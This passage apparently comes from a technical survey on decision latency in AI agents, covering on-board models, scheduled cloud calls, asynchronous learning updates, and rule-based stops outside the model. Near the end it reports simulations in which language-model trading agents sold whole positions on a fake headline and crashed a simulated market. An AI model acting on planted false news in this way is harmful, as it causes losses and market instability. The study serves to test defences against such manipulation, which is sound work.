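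Moving the model closer to the robot or the exchange reduces travel time without changing the model's decisions. This helps more when travel time is a larger share of the action age. For the Wi-Fi robot of Hirose and colleagues, travel time made up most of the action age, and moving the small model on board made most of the difference. A computer next to the exchange can help in the microsecond races described earlier. But for an agent that takes 187 seconds to decide, saving ten milliseconds on the way to the exchange shortens the action age by only about 0.005%.

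Calling a distant model less often can also save time and computing. *AceVLN* (2026) describes robots that follow written directions through simulated buildings, using a large model in the cloud and a small one on board. The system schedules its calls to the large model instead of making them at regular intervals, and it corrects on board for the age of the last answer. This cut the computing per decision from 9,450 to 4,620 billion operations and raised the success rate from 58.9% to 63.8%. The scheduling added about 17 milliseconds to each decision on the robot's own computer.

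Learning updates can also delay an agent that keeps learning while it works. In most reinforcement learning programs, the agent waits for each update to finish before it acts again. Yuan (2021), in *Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control of Physical Robots*, compared this with running the updates in a separate process. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist learned to point at a red dot on a monitor and to follow it when it moved. Updates took longer with larger images and larger batches of data. When the arm had to wait for them, it acted less often and learned much less well, but with separate updates it kept acting at a fixed rate and learned both tasks within two hours. Separate updates reduce skipped steps, but they need their own computing power, and the robot acts on a slightly older version of its policy.

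Developers can also use the same program for testing and live use, as LEAN does, but this is not enough if the simulated clock stops while the agent computes. Riemer and colleagues therefore recommend that the environment run in a process of its own. The step loop then becomes two loops:

```
environment, once per step:
    action = latest submitted action, or the default action
    latest_observation = advance(action)

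agent, as fast as it can:
    latest submitted action = policy(latest_observation)
```

The same agent loop can then control a simulator, a game or a robot. The agent still skips steps and acts on old observations, but both now show up in the test.

### Stops that do not wait for the model

Some decisions are too urgent for any of these methods. If a price collapses or a person steps in front of a robot, a simple rule can respond at once, while the model is still computing. TriFinger's limits on torque and speed, described earlier, are rules of this kind.

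Published trading agents mostly lack them. Besides the missing trading halts described earlier, Wang and Saxena found that none of the seven designs with released code enforces, outside the language model, a stop-loss (selling a position once it has lost a certain amount) or a limit on position size.

Wang and Saxena simulated the harm this could do. They gave three language models a fake headline about a stock they held, and all three sold their whole position. They then let 400 agents that behaved in the same way trade in a simulated market. The headline caused a crash in every run because all the agents sold everything within one decision cycle. In a separate test without fake news, the agents sold whenever prices fell, which deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

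None of the 300 runs with a fake headline triggered the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks. Automatic halts and fixed loss limits outside the model prevented both effects across 15 variations of the simulation. The result depends on the assumption that hundreds of agents react alike, which is more plausible when they use the same few models and news sources.

Rules like these need almost no computing, and their response time does not depend on the model's. But they produce lower-quality decisions because they do not account for why a price has moved. A halt that freezes all orders protects an agent from selling on a fake headline, but if the news is true, the agent is left holding a falling stock until the model finishes computing. A stop-loss would sell the stock whether the headline was true or fake. It also cannot guarantee the sale price. If a stock closes at $40 and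 opens the next morning at $36, a stop set at $39 sells at about $36.
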